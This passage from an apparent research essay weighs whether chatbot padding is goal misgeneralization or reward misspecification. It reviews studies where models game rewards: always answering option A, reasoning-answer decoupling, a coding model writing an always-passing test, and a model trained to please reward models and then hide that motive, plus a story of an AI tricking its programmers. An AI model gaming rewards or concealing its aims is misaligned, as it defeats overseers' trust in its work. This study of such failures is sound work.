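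The comparison doesn't show what preference training adds, though. Two of the three chatbots that Lin and colleagues examined had only supervised fine-tuning, and the third had both that and RLHF. The method also makes agreement more likely, because the pretrained model only has to continue an answer the chatbot has already started.

A comparison of top-ranked tokens could even miss a large change in length. Suppose that after each paragraph a model stops with a probability of 45% and otherwise starts another. Its answers average 2.2 paragraphs. If training lowers the probability to 25%, they average four. Starting another paragraph is the most likely choice in both cases, so the comparison would find no difference. A small change in a decision made once per paragraph can therefore nearly double the length of an answer.

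*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical argument for why early tokens matter so much. For training on pairs of refusals and harmful answers, it derives conditions under which the learning signal from supervised fine-tuning or DPO comes mainly from the first few tokens, leaving the model's later behaviour close to that of the pretrained model. The same reasoning would fit list openings, but it fits length less well because the decision to stop comes at the end of an answer.

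With DPO, the same network selects a cue and changes its style. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) cites earlier work which found that DPO favours behaviours that are easy to tell apart statistically over those that match human values. Responses that differ in length or formatting are easy to tell apart.

*What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) accepts that much of the difference between pretrained models and chatbots lies in a narrow set of stylistic tokens, but argues that reasoning ability may not be so superficial. Training on difficult problems may therefore do more than change how likely a model is to use each of its existing styles, although it could do that too.

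### Whether better judges will solve the problem

If length matters because reward models measure quality poorly, better reward models should rely less on length. In the example, reducing the error variance from 1 to 0.25 lowers the weight on length from 0.29 to 0.125. But optimization amplifies the remaining weight. If a policy trained on the predicted quality with β at 0.12, an extra standard deviation of length would still multiply an answer's odds by 2.8, compared with 10.8 before the improvement.

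Newer reward models are less biased by length. Fein and colleagues had their five reward models choose the best of 64 solutions to school mathematics problems. Removing the length direction cut the average absolute correlation between length and reward from 0.076 to 0.007, but raised accuracy only from 62.1% to 62.8%. Length was apparently no longer a major source of error on this task.

Other simple cues still affected these models. Fein and colleagues found that moving the correct option in a multiple-choice question affected all five, with deviations of 2% to 28%. All five also penalized stated uncertainty. The argument about length applies to confidence too, because a confident tone is easy to detect and probably correlates with correctness in much of the training data. The effect of position is harder to explain this way, unless the training data happened to favour some positions.

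A judge that reasons before scoring could assess quality even more accurately, especially when it can check the answer. Its advantage would be smaller on essays or personal advice, where there may be nothing definite to check. Developers can also tell a judge what to look for. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) found that simple explanations in a prompt could steer which features a model used. But it notes that ease of extraction is hard to define for models that learn from a prompt, so the fine-tuning experiments may not predict which cues a prompted judge will use.

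Developers can also weaken the correlation between length and quality by collecting new labels on the trained policy's answers. If the policy has started padding everything, length will be a poor predictor of quality in those answers. In the example, lowering the correlation from 0.5 to 0.1 reduces length's weight from 0.29 to 0.05, even if the reward model measures quality no better than before. This works only if raters judge the padded answers accurately.

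## How learned cues and habits carry over to new situations

Length is awkward for studying whether a policy uses a learned cue or habit in new situations, because longer answers are sometimes better. The position of an option in a multiple-choice question doesn't affect whether the option is correct, so it's easier to tell when a model is relying on position for no good reason.

### When the right answer is always A

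The closest language-model counterpart of the cheese maze is the experiment by Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They turned school mathematics problems into questions with four options, and used GPT-4.1-mini to write wrong options that matched common mistakes. They then trained ten models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families with GRPO on 1,266 of these questions. The correct option was always A in the biased version of the training set, while the unbiased version had the same questions with their options shuffled. The models earned reward for choosing the correct letter and using the right format, so every reward was accurate in both versions.

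The test used 135 new questions with shuffled options. After biased training, Llama 3.1 8B chose A 94% of the time and got 31% of the questions right, where guessing would get 25%. Without the bias, it chose A 26% of the time and got 82% right. Several smaller models also chose A more than 90% of the time after biased training, but the larger Qwen models mostly did not pick up the bias and stayed accurate.

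Some of the affected models could still do the mathematics. One question asked for the difference in price between a $9 juice box and an $11 one. A biased Qwen model with three billion parameters correctly worked out $2, which was option D, but answered A, which was $3. Mishra and colleagues call this reasoning-answer decoupling. They found it in 19% of this model's responses when they used a program to compare the last number in the reasoning with the correct answer, and in 66% when they had GPT-4.1-mini judge whether the reasoning supported the correct solution.

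Both measures of decoupling rose sharply for this model, from zero to 19% by the program's count and from 6% to 66% by the judge's, but the true rate is uncertain. The program misses correct reasoning that ends with some other number, while the judge may overcount. Even after unbiased training, the judge found decoupling in 22% of responses from the smallest Qwen model, compared with the program's 1.5%.

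The order of training may have encouraged the split. The models gave only a letter in the first stage, a letter followed by reasoning in the second, and reasoning followed by a letter in the last. A model could have learned to answer A before it had a chance to reason its way to an answer, so the experiment provides less evidence about models that reason first throughout training.

### Other subjects and further training

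The preference for A carried over to questions unlike those in training. Mishra and colleagues used 50 questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects such as biology, logic and management. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model chose A 77% of the time after biased training, compared with 27% after unbiased training. With so few questions, the exact size of the increase is uncertain, but it is far too large to be chance.

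They also asked the models to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work. When killing was option A, the biased 1.5-billion-parameter model chose it in 84% of 50 samples. When the researchers swapped the options, it never chose killing. The model was evidently following the option's position rather than a preference for violence, and its explanation even warned against the option it had chosen. However, the test used only one prompt, and most of the larger models almost never picked the harmful option.

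The researchers then trained the biased models for another 200 steps on shuffled questions. This almost eliminated decoupling in the three-billion-parameter Qwen model. But in two of the three training runs, the 1.5-billion-parameter model still answered A on about 84% of the MMLU questions. That model also still chose killing 70% of the time when it was option A. A developer who tested only the mathematics questions used in training could wrongly conclude that the habit was gone, even though it persisted on other tasks.

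This bears on whether a policy that already pads its answers would stop if trained on a better reward, which the attempts to correct length bias left open. By analogy, its answers might become concise on the kinds of prompts used in the new training and stay padded on others. The analogy is loose because length is a much weaker cue than a position that is always right, and a weaker cue may be easier to unlearn.

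### Why a perfect shortcut beats imperfect skill

Solving the problem and choosing A both earn full reward when the solver is right, but even a good solver makes mistakes. Always choosing A therefore earns more in biased training than honest work does. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, provide a simple model of what reinforcement learning does in such a case. They treat the language model as a mixture of fixed policies,

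π(y | x) = Σ_i w_i · π_i(y | x)

where w_i is the probability of following policy i. Each weight depends on an adjustable number η_i, with w_i proportional to exp(η_i). If r_i is the average training reward of policy i and r̄ is the average for the whole mixture, training that follows the gradient of expected reward changes η_i at the rate

w_i · (r_i − r̄)

Policies with above-average training reward gain weight, and in the long run only those with the highest training reward keep any. Their behaviour on inputs outside training does not affect how much weight they get.

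With just two policies, the formula implies that the logarithm of the odds w₁/w₂ changes at the rate

2 · w₁ · w₂ · (r₁ − r₂)

Suppose that policy 1 always chooses A and policy 2 solves problems with 82% accuracy. The difference in reward is 0.18. If the solver were 98% accurate, the difference would be 0.02 and the shortcut would initially spread nine times more slowly. The starting weights matter about as much. A model that follows the shortcut 10% of the time has a w₁ · w₂ of 0.09, compared with about 0.01 for one that follows it 1% of the time. A strong solver that seldom answers by position could therefore finish training before the shortcut became much more common.

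This may be why the larger Qwen models resisted collapse, though nobody has tested this explanation on them. Accuracy can't be the whole explanation, since Llama 3.1 8B was quite accurate and still collapsed.

Barzdukas and colleagues also prove that if several policies tie for the highest reward, the one that starts with more weight gains weight relative to the others as long as some worse policy remains. In this idealized setting, a habit that is already common can become more common without receiving extra reward. For example, a language model that starts out wordy could become wordier even if concise answers receive the same reward.

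Their main experiment used a small Gemma model, which they fine-tuned to answer under one of two names. "Alice" answered questions labelled "Distribution: A" correctly and refused those labelled "Distribution: B". "Bob" did the reverse. After reinforcement learning on A-labelled questions only, the model almost always answered as Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% under label A and fell from 40% to zero under label B, although the underlying questions were identical. Because the researchers built in the two personalities, the result shows that reinforcement learning can select between personalities a model already has, but not how often ordinary training creates them.

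### Two earlier language-model examples

Shah and colleagues looked for goal misgeneralization in language models in 2022. One of their examples involved no training, only a prompt. They gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten worked dialogues in which it evaluated expressions such as x + y − 3 after asking the user for the values of the unknowns. Every example had exactly two unknowns. Gopher handled new expressions with one or three unknowns well, but when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" and gave the answer only after the user had told it. The prompt included an instruction to give the value once all the variables were known, but the ten dialogues were equally consistent with always asking at least one question.

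The other example is less clear. Asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, InstructGPT suggested hiding small items in clothing, switching bar codes and bribing an employee. Shah and colleagues speculate that nearly all its training questions had been innocent, so being informative had always been right. But they also note that OpenAI had told its labellers to put helpfulness above harmlessness during training, so the labellers might have preferred this answer. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that labellers disagreed about such answers, which made the rewards noisy. Without the original ratings, we can't tell which explanation is right, and the same is often true of habits such as padding.

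### Goblins outside the Nerdy persona

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a better-documented case, in which its models began to fill their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. By GPT-5.4, the company had noticed that the word was most common in responses to users who had selected a personality called "Nerdy", which placed an instruction to be a nerdy, playful mentor before the conversation. This personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin", or about 78 times as many per response as elsewhere.

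OpenAI had used a separate reward to train the Nerdy personality. It compared responses to the same task and found that, in 76.2% of the datasets it audited, this reward tended to score responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than those without either word. The responses with creatures may have scored higher only because they were more playful, but either way the model was usually rewarded more for mentioning them.

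The reward applied only when the Nerdy instruction was present. Yet as creature words became more common with that instruction during training, they also became more common without it, by nearly the same proportion. The absolute increases could still be very different. For example, the rate would triple in both cases if it rose from 3% to 9% with the instruction and from 0.04% to 0.12% without it. The habit could therefore spread well beyond the persona and still be far more frequent within it.

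This could have happened in two ways. The same network produces the responses with and without the instruction, so an update that makes goblins more likely in one case can make them more likely in the other. The parallel increase during training is good evidence for this direct transfer. The habit could also have spread through the training data, because developers reuse model outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning. If some of those outputs contain goblins, the next model learns the habit by imitation, regardless of which responses are rewarded.

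OpenAI found many uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. That model used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy personality after its launch. This fits the loop, but GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the faulty reward may still have been in use. OpenAI reports no training run that removed only the reused data or only the reward, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

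OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. A similar loop for length would be much harder to break, because unnecessary paragraphs are harder to search for than the word "goblin".

### When a persona's habits spread

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) reproduced the goblin mentions under controlled conditions. They fine-tuned two small models on answers that mentioned goblins, always with the same system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation), and then counted the mentions under other system prompts. They repeated this with 15 system prompts and three other behaviours, including keeping mathematical reasoning short.

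How far the habit spread depended heavily on the system prompt used in training. A Llama model trained with "You are a helpful assistant" mentioned goblins in 60.1% of its answers under that prompt and in 50.5% under others. When the researchers trained with the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy instruction instead, the habit hardly spread, and the rate under the training prompt was 61.9 percentage points higher than the average under other prompts.

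Zhao and colleagues think that whether a behaviour learned under one prompt carries over to others depends on how far that prompt moves the model from its default persona, the helpful assistant it plays without special instructions. To measure this, they averaged the network's internal activity over 10,000 web texts under each prompt and compared it with the average under the default prompt. The further a prompt was from the default, the more a behaviour learned under it tended to stay confined to that prompt. The correlation, averaged over the four behaviours, was 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other.

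By this account, a padding habit should spread easily, because developers do much of their preference training with generic prompts or none. A habit learned under a persona should spread less, so the spread of OpenAI's goblins is a little surprising.

Earlier training may help to explain why OpenAI's models mentioned goblins outside the Nerdy persona. Zhao and colleagues trained some models on goblins twice, first without a system prompt and then under one of three personas. Outside the persona, these models mentioned goblins in 68.0% of answers, compared with 46.4% after the initial training alone and 0.4% after the persona training alone. The persona training therefore added more than 20 percentage points after the initial training, but had almost no effect without it. If reused outputs had already taught OpenAI's models to mention goblins in ordinary conversations, the effect of later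 rewards for the Nerdy persona could have spread in the same way. This is only a possibility, since Zhao and colleagues used imitation instead of reinforcement learning in this experiment, and their models were far smaller than OpenAI's.

The researchers also confined the habit by adding a KL penalty that applied only to answers under the default prompt and kept them close to the original model's. In a Qwen model trained with the helpful-assistant prompt, the penalty cut the goblin rate outside that prompt from 39.4% to 4.5%, while the rate under it stayed at about 60%. Developers wouldn't need to know about a habit in advance to contain it this way. But the penalty preserves whatever the original model did by default, so it wouldn't help with padding that was already there.

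### A habit or an aim

A model that mentions goblins because its training rewarded mentions of goblins has a habit. A model could instead aim for whatever reward models score highly, and pad its answers only because it has learned that longer answers score higher. The habit and the aim would look alike until the model learned of a new feature that earns reward. Only a model with the aim would then adopt that feature.

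Anthropic researchers built a model of the second kind for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), then challenged four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) replicated the model with Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They first trained it on artificial documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as favoring chocolate in recipes, unnecessary decimal places and film recommendations. *Split Personality Training* (2026) notes that the biases are fictional, so a model is unlikely to have learned the whole set from ordinary text.

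The researchers then applied DPO. They sampled several answers to each prompt, scored each one by how many of the relevant biases it exploited, and used high-scoring answers as the chosen responses and low-scoring ones as the rejected responses. They held out five biases by discarding any example where one of these applied or appeared in the answer.

DPO nevertheless made the model exploit both the trained and the held-out biases more often. Since no preference pair had favoured the held-out features, the model must have connected them with the rewarded ones through the documents, rather than learning a set of separate habits. Sheshadri and colleagues also found an internal pattern that became active when the model added film recommendations, decimal places or population figures, and when it read the documents about the biases. They conclude that the model has internalized the objective of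 pleasing reward models.

DPO may simply have taught the model to behave like the AI models in the documents, which describe how biased training affects their behavior. The model would then show all 52 features without aiming at reward. The internal pattern also fits this explanation, since it shows only that the features are linked. Fine-tuning on the high-scoring answers without the rejected ones generalized less well, so the outcome also depended on the training method.

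At first, the model could describe its supposed motives. When a user asked why it had given a figure both as a percentage and as odds, and why it had recommended documentaries, it attributed both to biases in reward models. After further training to hide these motives, it almost never admitted them, even under questioning designed to make it confess. Auditors may therefore need to look beyond a model's answers. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares the probabilities that a model assigns to words before and after fine-tuning. On models with planted biases, the words whose probabilities increased most were related to about a third of the biases. The method requires access to the earlier model, which outsiders often lack.

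None of this is evidence that ordinary preference training produces a model with such an aim, because the researchers had to supply the documents and the matching preferences. But the design could be adapted to test models that pad their answers. Researchers could fine-tune a wordy model on documents claiming that current reward models favour some harmless, unusual feature, such as ending each paragraph with a question. If the model started using the feature without being rewarded for it, and a similar model without preference training did not, that would suggest such an aim. Telling the model in a prompt that graders like short answers would be a poor test, since the model might take the remark as a request.

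### Asking for a shorter answer

The simplest way to shorten a chatbot's answers is to ask it to be brief. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, measured the effect on seven open models, four of them large (32 to 405 billion parameters). The prompts asked for at most 50 words on mathematics and 10 on reading comprehension. The large models' median answer fell 60%, from 197 tokens to 78. When the prompt asked for only the final answer, the median was still 57 tokens.

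Asking for brevity clearly curbs the habit of writing long answers, though perhaps not completely. Fifty words of ordinary English come to fewer than 70 tokens, so at least some of the brief answers probably exceeded their limits. A bare answer to a multiple-choice question should take only a few tokens.

Brevity also raised the large models' accuracy by 26 percentage points, from about 40%. Hakim concludes that large models make mistakes by elaborating too much. This is hard to judge because Hakim had selected the 115 test problems from a set of 1,485 because large models did worse than small ones on them with ordinary prompts. The models always chose their most likely next token, so the same prompts would reproduce the same failures, and almost any change of wording might have improved the score. The gap between large and small models also did not shrink on reading comprehension. The reduction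 in length is more trustworthy, although it too comes from these unusual problems.

*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) cites earlier research suggesting that models often use more words than necessary even when told to be concise. The wordy answers were often less accurate and tended to occur when the model was uncertain. Some of the extra length may therefore come from the model's difficulty with the question rather than from a style learned from preference labels.

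Alyosify, Imbabi and colleagues (2026), in *Say Less, Mean Better*, consider it hard to control length by prompting without making answers incomplete. Their method combines an instruction with an adjustment to the probability of the token that ends the answer, based on the answer's length and the model's uncertainty. It then checks that the answer is complete enough to stop. The shortened answers scored 8.04 out of 10 for quality, compared with 8.42 for the originals and 6.46 for the originals cut off at the same length. Most of the extra text was therefore unnecessary, but only if the model selected what to leave out.

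These measurements lack a useful comparison, which another experiment by Zhao and colleagues provides for a different habit. They trained a small Qwen model to accept harmful requests, and it then accepted all of them. A system prompt telling it to refuse such requests lowered the rate to 26.2%, but the original model accepted none with the same prompt, so the prompt only partly suppressed the learned habit. Similarly, a chatbot that writes less when asked may still be padding its answers, so they should be compared with those of a similar model that never learned to pad and received the same request.

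Some learned behaviours persist even when the prompt forbids them. When Zhao and colleagues used GRPO to train a model on programming tasks with a flawed grader, it learned to cheat by supplying its own test that always passed. It cheated in 49.8% of its answers under the training prompt and 53.6% under a prompt that told it not to. Style is probably easier to override, because chatbots get plenty of training on requests for shorter or plainer answers. OpenAI relied on this when it added an instruction not to mention goblins to its programming tool, Codex, though it hasn't published how well the instruction worked.

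Raters who generally prefer long answers would still mark down an essay if the user had asked for a sentence. So a chatbot that shortens its answers on request can write concisely, but its usual length could still come from either its reward or the way it generalized from training.

None of these experiments tested whether asking a model for prose stops it from writing lists. Researchers could easily test this by giving a model the same questions with no instruction, with a request for prose, and with a request for prose made several turns earlier, then counting the lists in each case. The last condition matters most to users, who usually state such a preference once and expect it to hold.

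## Misgeneralized goal or misspecified reward: the arguments

Suppose a user asks a chatbot when the Eiffel Tower opened. The chatbot answers "1889", then adds two paragraphs about the tower's height and its popularity with tourists. The reward model used to train the chatbot scores this answer 2.0 and a bare "1889" 1.5. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, these scores predict that 62% of raters would choose the long answer, but only 30% do when the developers ask them. Two people can accept all these facts and still disagree about whether the chatbot has a misgeneralized goal or a misspecified reward.

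### The case for misspecification

The argument that padding is not goal misgeneralization has three premises:

1. The reward in preference training is the reward model's score.
2. Longer answers got higher scores during training.
3. Goal misgeneralization requires correct feedback in training.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow from these. If the longer answers in training were better, the feedback was correct to score them higher. The argument needs the stronger claim that long answers scored higher than their content justified. The rewritten pairs of Bharadwaj and colleagues support this claim for some reward models, which chose the wordier version far more often than people did. The claim is doubtful for several of the newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested, whose scores hardly rose with length on ordinary answers. If a policy trained on one of those models still pads its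 answers, the argument doesn't explain why.

Whether the premise about correct feedback holds depends on a vague definition. For reinforcement learning, Shah and colleagues count the reward for each action as part of the training data. A chatbot's training data would then include the score of every answer the policy wrote, and a single inflated score would be incorrect feedback. But nearly all real training data contains some errors. If the coin had given no reward in one CoinRun level in 100,000, nobody would blame this for the agent's habit of running to the right. The wrong scores therefore matter only if they caused the behaviour.

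Most of the disagreement is about whether the reward model's score is the right standard. The best reason to accept it is that the labels affect the policy only through the scores. If a programmer had written a function that gave the same scores, training would have gone the same way. The length-only reward that Singhal and colleagues used was a handwritten function, and it is plainly misspecified as a measure of quality. It would be odd to call the same scores correct because a network had computed them.

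On the other hand, nobody specified a bonus for length. The designers write the raters' instructions and choose the prompts and training loss, but the policy's reward comes from a reward model. "The specification" could reasonably mean either the designers' instructions and choices or the reward model's output.

If the raters' judgment is the specification, the bare "1889" is the correct answer and the reward model has departed from the specification. But raters often disagree, and when they do, there is no single judgment to use as the specification. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites studies in which annotators agreed with each other, or with the researchers, 63% to 77% of the time.

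Comparisons also record only which answer wins, not by how much. In an example from the same survey, evaluators always value one kind of action at 1. They value a second kind at 10 in 40% of cases, but overlook its merits and value it at 0 in the rest. The second kind's average value to them is 4, but it loses 60% of comparisons. Similarly, an answer with background paragraphs that slightly please most raters could beat a short answer that saves a few readers a lot of time. The raters would be reporting their preferences honestly, but a reward model that learned their labels perfectly would still favour the less useful answer.

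The designers' intention is a stricter standard, because raters can be wrong about what helps them. *ODIN* notes that a wordy, well-formatted but less helpful answer can often deceive both human evaluators and language models. A reward model that reproduced these mistaken judgments would be misspecified by this standard.

Taken far enough, this standard leaves no room for misgeneralization. Alignment researchers often call misspecification "outer" misalignment and misgeneralization "inner" misalignment. Wentworth argues in *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* that the outer problem is solved only if every system that performs well in training would also perform well in deployment. The mouse performed well in training and badly afterwards, so even the maze is an outer failure. This view is consistent, and it rightly draws attention to the choice of training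 levels as well as the reward. But it puts a chatbot whose reward model overvalues length in the same category as one that pads despite an accurate reward model, although the two need different repairs.

### The case for misgeneralization

In the opposing argument, the labels are the feedback, and the reward model and policy together are the learner. If the labels are acceptable, the learner had correct feedback. Length was confounded with quality in those labels, the learner adopted it as a cue, and the cue fails once optimization produces answers unlike the labelled ones. Each of these steps has a counterpart in the mouse's training.

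*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) supports the last step by describing reward hacking as a kind of distribution shift. Developers collect labels on one set of answers, but the optimized policy writes different ones, so the reward model has to extrapolate to styles and lengths that were rare in its training data. The book measures this with a generalization gap, which is the reward model's accuracy at predicting raters' preferences on the original kind of answer minus its accuracy on the policy's answers. If the gap were zero and the reward model still favoured padding, the raters would probably be favouring padding too.

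The policy causes this shift itself, whereas researchers moved the mouse's cheese. But Shah and colleagues have already called a case like this goal misgeneralization. Their agent earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing. It learned continuously, with no separate test phase. At first it was so clumsy that chopping faster always earned more reward. Once it became skilled, it cut down nearly all the trees, and its reward stayed close to zero for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. All its feedback had been correct, but its own skill had made chopping as fast as possible the wrong goal.

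A policy that learns to write very long answers creates a new situation, much as the tree-chopping agent did. That agent then received an appropriately low reward and eventually recovered, whereas a policy trained on a fixed reward model that overvalues length keeps receiving high scores for padding.

Researchers already treat PPO's critic as part of the learner, which gives some precedent for treating the reward model the same way. When the CoinRun critic learned to value the wall instead of the coin, Langosco and colleagues treated this as the agent's mistake, not as a fault in the reward. A reward model is also a learned network whose estimates train another network. But the game's true reward kept correcting the critic throughout training, while developers usually stop updating the reward model before they optimize the policy. After that, the labels can't correct either network, which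 makes it harder to regard the reward model and policy as a single learner.

The argument also depends on the labels being acceptable, which varies by habit. It works fairly well for jargon, which people disliked when it added nothing, but badly for lists, because the raters chose them about as often as the reward models did.

### Reward-model misgeneralization as a middle position

A third description combines parts of both arguments. The policy did what its reward favoured, but the reward was wrong because the reward model had misgeneralized from acceptable labels. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists this problem separately from policies that learn the wrong goal from correct rewards. It says reward models can become poor proxies even when every training label is correct.

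Collecting more labels of the same kind may not help. *Reward Bias Substitution* explains that many reward functions fit the same comparisons however large the dataset is, so a spurious feature can be indistinguishable from one that matters. Rankings also don't determine how large the differences in reward are. A reward model that gave the two Eiffel Tower answers 2.5 and 1.5 would rank them in the same order as one that gave them 2.0 and 1.5. With β at 0.25, however, the ideal policy would multiply the long answer's odds by about 55 under the first model and 7.4 under the second. Two reward models can therefore score equally well on a ranking test but produce policies that pad their answers to very different degrees.

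*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) identifies three tasks outside language modelling in which preference learning often produced a misaligned reward. It reports that the learned reward looked close to the true reward on the training data, but policies optimized for it earned high learned reward and poor true reward. Some of the failures went away when the researchers stopped giving the reward model features that did not cause the true reward, which is good evidence that those features were responsible. Length is harder to test this way, because a network that reads a whole answer can also detect how long it is.

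*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this failure "reward confusion" and describes it as causal confusion, meaning reliance on spurious correlations, during reward learning. It also cites CoinRun as a case where causal confusion gives an agent the wrong goal. On this account, the same kind of error can occur in the network that scores answers or in the one that writes them.

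The middle position fits the Eiffel Tower example well, because the raters prefer the short answer but the reward model doesn't score it higher. It fits some real cases less well. Singhal and colleagues identify reward models as the dominant source of length bias, but they also describe these models as fragile and easily influenced by length biases in the preference data. Where the labels favour length without good reason, they are partly to blame.

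### The problem of DPO

DPO has no separate reward model that could be the source of a bias. Park and colleagues remark that this makes reward over-optimization "harder to define", and it also makes the distinction between a bad reward and a bad generalization harder to define.

Suppose two developers have the same acceptable labels. One trains a reward model and then uses PPO, the other uses DPO, and both end up with a policy that gives the long answer about the Eiffel Tower. By the argument for misspecification, the PPO policy had a bad reward. The DPO policy received only the labels, which were correct, so its padding looks like misgeneralization. But it would be strange if the kind of failure depended on the developer's choice of method, since DPO starts from the same formula for the ideal policy as PPO with a KL penalty.

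One response is to treat DPO's implicit reward, β · log(π/π_ref), as the training reward. This makes the two policies comparable, but it also makes misgeneralization impossible to detect by the footnote's test. For any prompt, take the average implicit reward of the policy's own answers and subtract the average for the reference model's answers. The result is

β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + β · KL(π_ref ‖ π)

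Neither divergence can be negative, so however badly a DPO policy behaves on a new prompt, its answers score on average at least as well as the reference model's under its own implicit reward. Unlike the mouse, it can't fail by that standard. Its behavior has to be judged against the labels or the raters' judgment instead, and anyone who accepts this for DPO needs a reason to use a different standard for PPO.

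### Whether a style habit is a goal

Some people would reject both labels because a stylistic habit is not a goal. *Outer vs inner misalignment* (Ngo, 2022) supports this view. It defines a policy's goals as its internal representations of features of outcomes, provided these representations correlate strongly with how much the policy values those outcomes. Under this definition, a policy without such goals is neither aligned nor misaligned. The objection is stronger against "misgeneralized goal" than against "misspecified reward", since a reward can favour the wrong answers whatever the policy learns from it.

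Shah and colleagues' three requirements for goal misgeneralization don't include an internal goal, but padding may not meet them either. They require good behaviour in training and bad behaviour in the new setting, which rules out a chatbot that padded its answers to the training prompts just as much. Padding more easily meets the requirement of robust capabilities, since a padded answer is often fluent and correct.

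The main difficulty is attributing a goal to the policy, which requires the policy to be close to optimal at some task. "Write as much as possible" doesn't fit a chatbot that adds two paragraphs when it could have added twenty. "Write about 200 words" or "look thorough" may fit better, but if we choose the description after seeing the answers, we can find one that fits almost any habit.

Young (2025), in *Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion*, suggests a different goal. If length is spuriously correlated with quality in the reward model, a wordy policy's goal may have drifted from what people want to maximizing the reward model's output. This would be a real goal, but one the training reward specified, so it supports misspecification. Young also considers a policy that has a better idea of what people want but pads strategically because the reward model is scoring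 it. To tell the two policies apart, he proposes checking whether behavior improves when the reward mechanism or the observation context changes. A policy that kept padding might have the drifted goal or just a habit.

Langosco and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices suggests a more useful experiment. One explanation of the padding is that the policy follows a fixed rule of adding background after answering. The other is that it aims to reach about 200 words by whatever means are available. Researchers could use the prompt to forbid background and see whether the policy fills the space with examples or a summary. Suppose a policy with the aim would do so 80% of the time, and one with the fixed rule 10% of the time. If the policy filled the space in four of five trials, that result would be about 900 times as likely under the aim as under the rule. If it did so in only one, the result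 would be about 50 times as likely under the rule as under the aim. Under the full definition, the conclusion would also depend on the prior weight given to each explanation.

The policies that Singhal and colleagues trained on length alone provide a little evidence of an aim, since they seem to have reached their target by becoming more descriptive rather than by repeating a stock phrase. There is less reason to attribute an aim to the policies that always choose option A, because "answer A" is about as simple as a rule can be. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* nevertheless calls them a language-model instance of goal misgeneralization. Their feedback was clearly correct, but whether they have a goal is more debatable.

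A chatbot that reliably picks the longer of two answers need not be trying to make its own answers long, so consistent choices would not settle whether it has a misgeneralized goal. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first confirmed that language models choose coherently between outcomes, then offered the models preferred outcomes in connection with other tasks. None of the models produced better work for an outcome it had ranked highly than for a low-ranked one or none at all. The models may already have been doing their best, or may not have treated the offers as real.

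The broader definitions were meant to avoid questions about what a model is trying to do. In a footnote, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* defines "goal" to include goal-directed behaviour in general, not only attempts to reach a particular state. Under that definition, padding could count as a goal if it adapted to circumstances as goal-directed behaviour does.

### Three schemes for sorting failures

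Rohin Shah, who was first author on *Goal Misgeneralization*, later came to think that sorting failures into these two categories is usually a mistake. He gave more than ten alignment researchers a story about an AI system that writes changes to software. In training, programmers reward the useful changes and always judge correctly which ones are useful. After release, the system forces people to approve useless changes all day. Most of the researchers called this outer misalignment. Shah then added that the system had already been planning this during training, and had written useful changes to trick the programmers. Almost everyone called this version inner misalignment. But the second story only adds detail to the first, so anyone who found the second clearly inner should have found the first inner or ambiguous.

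Shah describes three ways to make the categories more precise. One, the objective-based scheme, compares the ideal objective (what the designers want), the design objective (what they use to build the system) and the revealed objective (what best describes its behaviour). A gap between ideal and design is outer misalignment, and a gap between design and revealed is inner misalignment. The classification of the Eiffel Tower answer therefore depends on the design objective. If it is the reward model's score, the failure is outer misalignment, because the long answer scores higher. If it is "write what raters would choose", the failure is inner misalignment.

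Shah's main objection to this scheme is that it depends on the reward that designers would have given in situations that never came up in training. One reply is that developers can often find this out by running the reward model or asking the raters. On this view, the real problem is that a hypothetical reward had no causal effect on the finished model, so classifying the model's failures by it makes no sense.

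This reply also counts against the footnote's test, which scores behaviour in the new environment. Such scores may still be useful evidence. If training included many short factual questions, the scores of 2.0 and 1.5 are a good guide to the scores that similar answers received in training, but they would be a poor guide if the question were unlike anything in training.

The generalization-based scheme avoids hypothetical rewards by looking only at the training data. It classes a failure as outer misalignment if the feedback there was bad, and as inner misalignment if the feedback was good but the model behaves badly elsewhere. The long answer about the Eiffel Tower is an outer failure if padded answers to factual questions got inflated scores during training. It is an inner failure if every training question called for a detailed answer and the reward model scored those answers fairly, even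 though the reward model also favours the long answer to the new question. The scheme still needs a definition of bad feedback and a rule for how much of it makes a failure outer.

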